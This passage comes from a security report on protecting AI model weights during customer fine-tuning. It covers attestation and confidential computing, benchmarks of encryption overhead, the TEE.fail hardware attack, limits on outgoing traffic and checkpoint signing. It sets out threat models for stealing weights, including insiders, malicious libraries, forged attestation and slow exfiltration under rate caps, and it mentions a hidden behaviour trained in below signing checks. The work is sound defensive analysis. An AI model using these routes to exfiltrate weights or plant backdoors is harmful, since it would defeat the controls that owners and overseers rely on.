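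In that planned use, AWS would look up the identifier and pass the weights to the training code "as if they were loaded from Amazon S3". The package protects the stored files, but the training machine receives the full weights. The protection therefore also depends on AWS controlling the training code.

| Attacker | What Amazon's rules block | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who wants to copy Nova | Running their own containers beside the weights; copying checkpoints in the normal way | Flaws in AWS's training program, which reads files the customer wrote |
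| Thief with the customer's credentials | The same | Using the tuned model through AWS until someone notices |
| AWS employee with access to the servers or buckets | Nothing, since AWS runs both | Weights in memory, in transit and in storage |
| Malicious library in Amazon's training image | Nothing while the job runs | Reading the weights and sending them out over the network |

Amazon owns both Nova and the cloud it runs on, so it doesn't have to trust another company with the model the way OpenAI and Anthropic have to trust Microsoft and AWS.

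### Encrypted memory and attestation

Confidential computing tries to remove the machine's operator from the list of people who can read the weights. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor or the host's operating system can read what a virtual machine holds. With confidential computing, a job starts roughly as follows:

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have. Intel's version of this is called TDX.
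2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine.
3. The CPU signs a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The owner of the weights checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurement with the software it expects.
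5. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Steps 3 and 4 are called attestation. They let OpenAI, for example, check a machine in Microsoft's data center before sending it any weights.

On servers with several GPUs, the protection also has to cover NVLink, the fast connection between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted on both connections and in GPU memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats GPU memory as safe because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, where it is hard to tap. The difference matters for training because GPU memory usually holds most of the job's state.

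Attestation covers the software loaded at launch, but not libraries the training program downloads afterwards. A malicious library already in the approved image would also pass the check. Training programs depend on so much outside code that the owner may not know everything it has approved. Confidential computing also doesn't separate the tenants of a pooled trainer, because one program inside the protected machine handles all their data.

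### Why encryption slows training

Encryption adds more overhead to training than to serving because the GPUs in a training job also exchange gradients, and often the weights, at every step. Under confidential computing, the sender has to encrypt each message and attach an authentication tag, a short code used to detect any change to the message. The receiver has to decrypt the message and check the tag.

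Lee and colleagues studied the simplest way to train on several GPUs, in which each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and the GPUs add up their gradients at every training step. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, first to add them up and then to share the totals. With four GPUs, each of these two stages takes three steps. Every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at each step, so a single exchange requires six encryptions and six decryptions per GPU. Each GPU added to the ring increases this by two of each.

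PyTorch makes this worse by splitting the gradients into many small exchanges. It sends them while the backward pass is still running, which normally saves time, but under confidential computing each exchange adds overhead. Four-GPU training steps took 8.68 times as long on average as they did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues then changed one setting so that PyTorch sent larger batches of gradients less often. GPT-2-XL was still 3.03 times slower on four GPUs and 1.62 times slower on two. At those speeds, few providers would protect multi-GPU jobs unless a customer or a model's owner insisted.

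### Measurements on Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can encrypt NVLink traffic in the connection itself, which the earlier Hopper generation couldn't do. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and an Intel CPU, running each workload with confidential computing on and off.

| Workload on eight GPUs | Off | On | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s per step | 15.8 s | 13% |
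| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit format | 14.5 s per step | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Training, mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s per step | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Serving, mixture of experts, 229 billion parameters | 2,582–2,586 tokens/s | 2,493–2,510 tokens/s | about 3% |

The paper's summary reports a 10 to 13 percent slowdown for training, which excludes the 8-bit run. Its figure of 1 to 3 percent for serving applies to well-configured software and long answers. With 256-token answers, serving slowed by about 14 percent, and one popular serving program without the necessary changes lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed on a single GPU.

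Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the technology's overhead is acceptable. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure. Their paired tests are a good way to measure speed, though one figure looks too favourable. They list a 10 percent loss for the operation that adds up data across GPUs, but their measurements fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16 percent loss.

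The new hardware probably explains much of the improvement since Lee and colleagues' tests, but the two studies also used different models and software and divided the work differently. Small messages are still slow on Blackwell, where the median delay for a short write between GPUs roughly quadrupled, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Software that sends many small gradients could therefore lose much more than 13 percent.

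A rank-16 LoRA job on the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 143 GB before activations, and a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory. The job can run on one GPU, where it has no NVLink traffic to encrypt. The most noticeable delay would come from loading the base model. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from the CPU at about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s unencrypted. Loading the 140 GB base model would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about three.

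Full fine-tuning of the same model would fit across all eight B200s. With ZeRO-3, each GPU receives about 370 GB per step. At Asad and Grunseid's measured speeds, the transfer would take 2.4 seconds with encryption and 2.0 seconds without it. The 0.4-second difference is a rough estimate because they didn't test this way of dividing the work.

One recommendation is to keep weights in GPU memory. Offloading master weights and optimizer moments to the host would keep them in the confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but the job would have to move data over the slow connection between the host and the GPU at every step. Anything offloaded to disk needs separate encryption.

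### Jobs on more than one server

Neither set of results covers training across several servers. This is a serious gap because Fireworks' full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model used 64 B200s, or eight servers of this size.

According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode on their hardware blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card. The data must go through the CPUs at both ends, over the encrypted path that runs at about 10 GB/s per GPU. Eight GPUs could therefore move at most about 80 GB/s, roughly a fifth of the 390 GB/s that two servers reached in *FlashNext-RL*, so the slowdown for large jobs could be much greater than 13 percent.

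The same restriction would affect reinforcement learning, since the fastest systems send new weights directly from the trainer's GPUs to the samplers' GPUs. Blocking that route would slow updates, but it would also prevent an attacker on a training host from using it to overwrite the samplers' weights.

A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU and a network card as trusted devices, so direct transfers could work without going through unprotected memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the system they tested did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

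### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing protects weights better from software on the host than from someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the CPU and its memory modules. They built the device for less than $1,000. The processors they tested encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, so repeated patterns leak information about the contents.

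The researchers used this method to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They also showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

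Lee and colleagues trust only the CPU and GPU packages and assume an attacker can tap the connections inside a server. They exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. GPU memory is inside the GPU package, but the CPU's memory is on separate modules, where TEE.fail works.

A stolen attestation key is worse than one compromised server because the attacker could use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the model's owner might then send that machine the key to the weights. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from specific processors that the cloud company has registered at a known site. This helps against outsiders, but the cloud company's own staff are most likely to have physical access. Confidential computing makes theft by them harder and riskier but doesn't rule it out.

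### Limits on outgoing traffic

A provider can limit how fast data leaves the training cluster, how much leaves in total, or both. A speed limit slows a theft, giving the provider time to notice it. A limit on the total can stop a patient thief, but only if it covers many jobs together, because every LoRA job on a given model holds the same frozen base. A thief who can reach a hundred jobs could take 100 MB from each and assemble a 10 GB compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning changes the weights so little that pieces from different jobs could probably be combined too.

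The provider also has to allow for traffic that a job needs. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes how Nova Forge customers can score the model's answers in their own environment. In HKU SPACE's *Deploying Multi-Turn RL Infrastructure for Amazon Nova on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, a copy of an AWS tutorial, the restricted servers generate the answers, and a message queue carries them to programs that the customer runs. A restricted group set up this way needs a permanent outbound route.

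Text takes little space, so the limit can still be tight. A job that generates a million tokens a minute produces only about 4 MB of text in that time. If the limit were set at that rate and a thief used all of it for weights, the three kinds of copy would take the following times.

| Copy | Size | Time at 4 MB a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bf16 model | 140 GB | 24 days |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter | 10 GB | 42 hours |
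| Rank-16 adapter | 0.4 GB | under 2 hours |

Sending weights in place of answers would also ruin the training, which might give the thief away sooner.

Like other network rules, the limit should apply outside the training server. For Nova on HyperPod, the customer chooses the private network the servers use, so AWS would have to enforce the limit before traffic reaches that network. Confidential computing makes this more important because the provider can no longer look inside the machine for signs of theft, though it can still measure how much data leaves and record where it goes.

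### Signing checkpoints

A signature lets a machine check that a checkpoint came from the right job and hasn't changed since. The signing key has to stay off the training hosts, so one workable design is:

1. The training hosts upload the parts of a checkpoint and send a hash of each part to a separate signing service.
2. The service confirms with the scheduler that these hosts are running the job they name.
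3. It signs a record containing the hashes, the job, the base model and the step number.
4. Any machine that loads the checkpoint checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.

The step number stops an attacker from replacing the newest checkpoint with an older one that also has a valid signature. For deltas, the record should also include the hash of the full snapshot they build on. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core could encrypt and authenticate 13.9 GB/s, so even the 840 GB of resumable state would take one core about a minute.

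Signing files and checking the signatures reveals changes made with a stolen storage credential. It would also have exposed the model swap that Unit 42 demonstrated on Vertex AI if the customer had signed the model before uploading it and Google's servers had checked the signature.

An attacker who controls the training hosts can submit altered weights for signing, so the service should check the contents too. In a LoRA job, it can reject anything except an adapter of the expected size. Full fine-tuning allows only a rough check. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight shouldn't move much more than 0.02 in 1,000 steps, so the service could refuse files with larger changes. But an attacker could carefully train in a hidden behaviour using changes well within that limit.

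### RAND's advice and the laboratories' standards

RAND's 2024 report recommends several of these measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing while the weights are in use. To resist the most capable states, it also recommends physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks for training.

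A supervised job could run on an isolated network fairly easily. It only needs to receive a dataset and send out a finished model, and for LoRA the outgoing file is small enough to inspect. Reinforcement learning with customers' own scoring programs can't be isolated this way, and neither can services such as Tinker, where the customer's program sends requests throughout the run. RAND's brief remarks on customer fine-tuning don't address this conflict with isolation.

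Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with more than 100 controls. These controls included early limits on the rate of outgoing traffic, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and a list of the programs that may run on staff devices. The standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

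The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

Neither company set separate rules in these standards for machines that run customers' fine-tuning jobs. Anthropic required itself to document how its models would meet the standard in other companies' environments, which would cover a cloud such as AWS. But Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model on AWS's tuning list, predates the models that the stricter standard covers.
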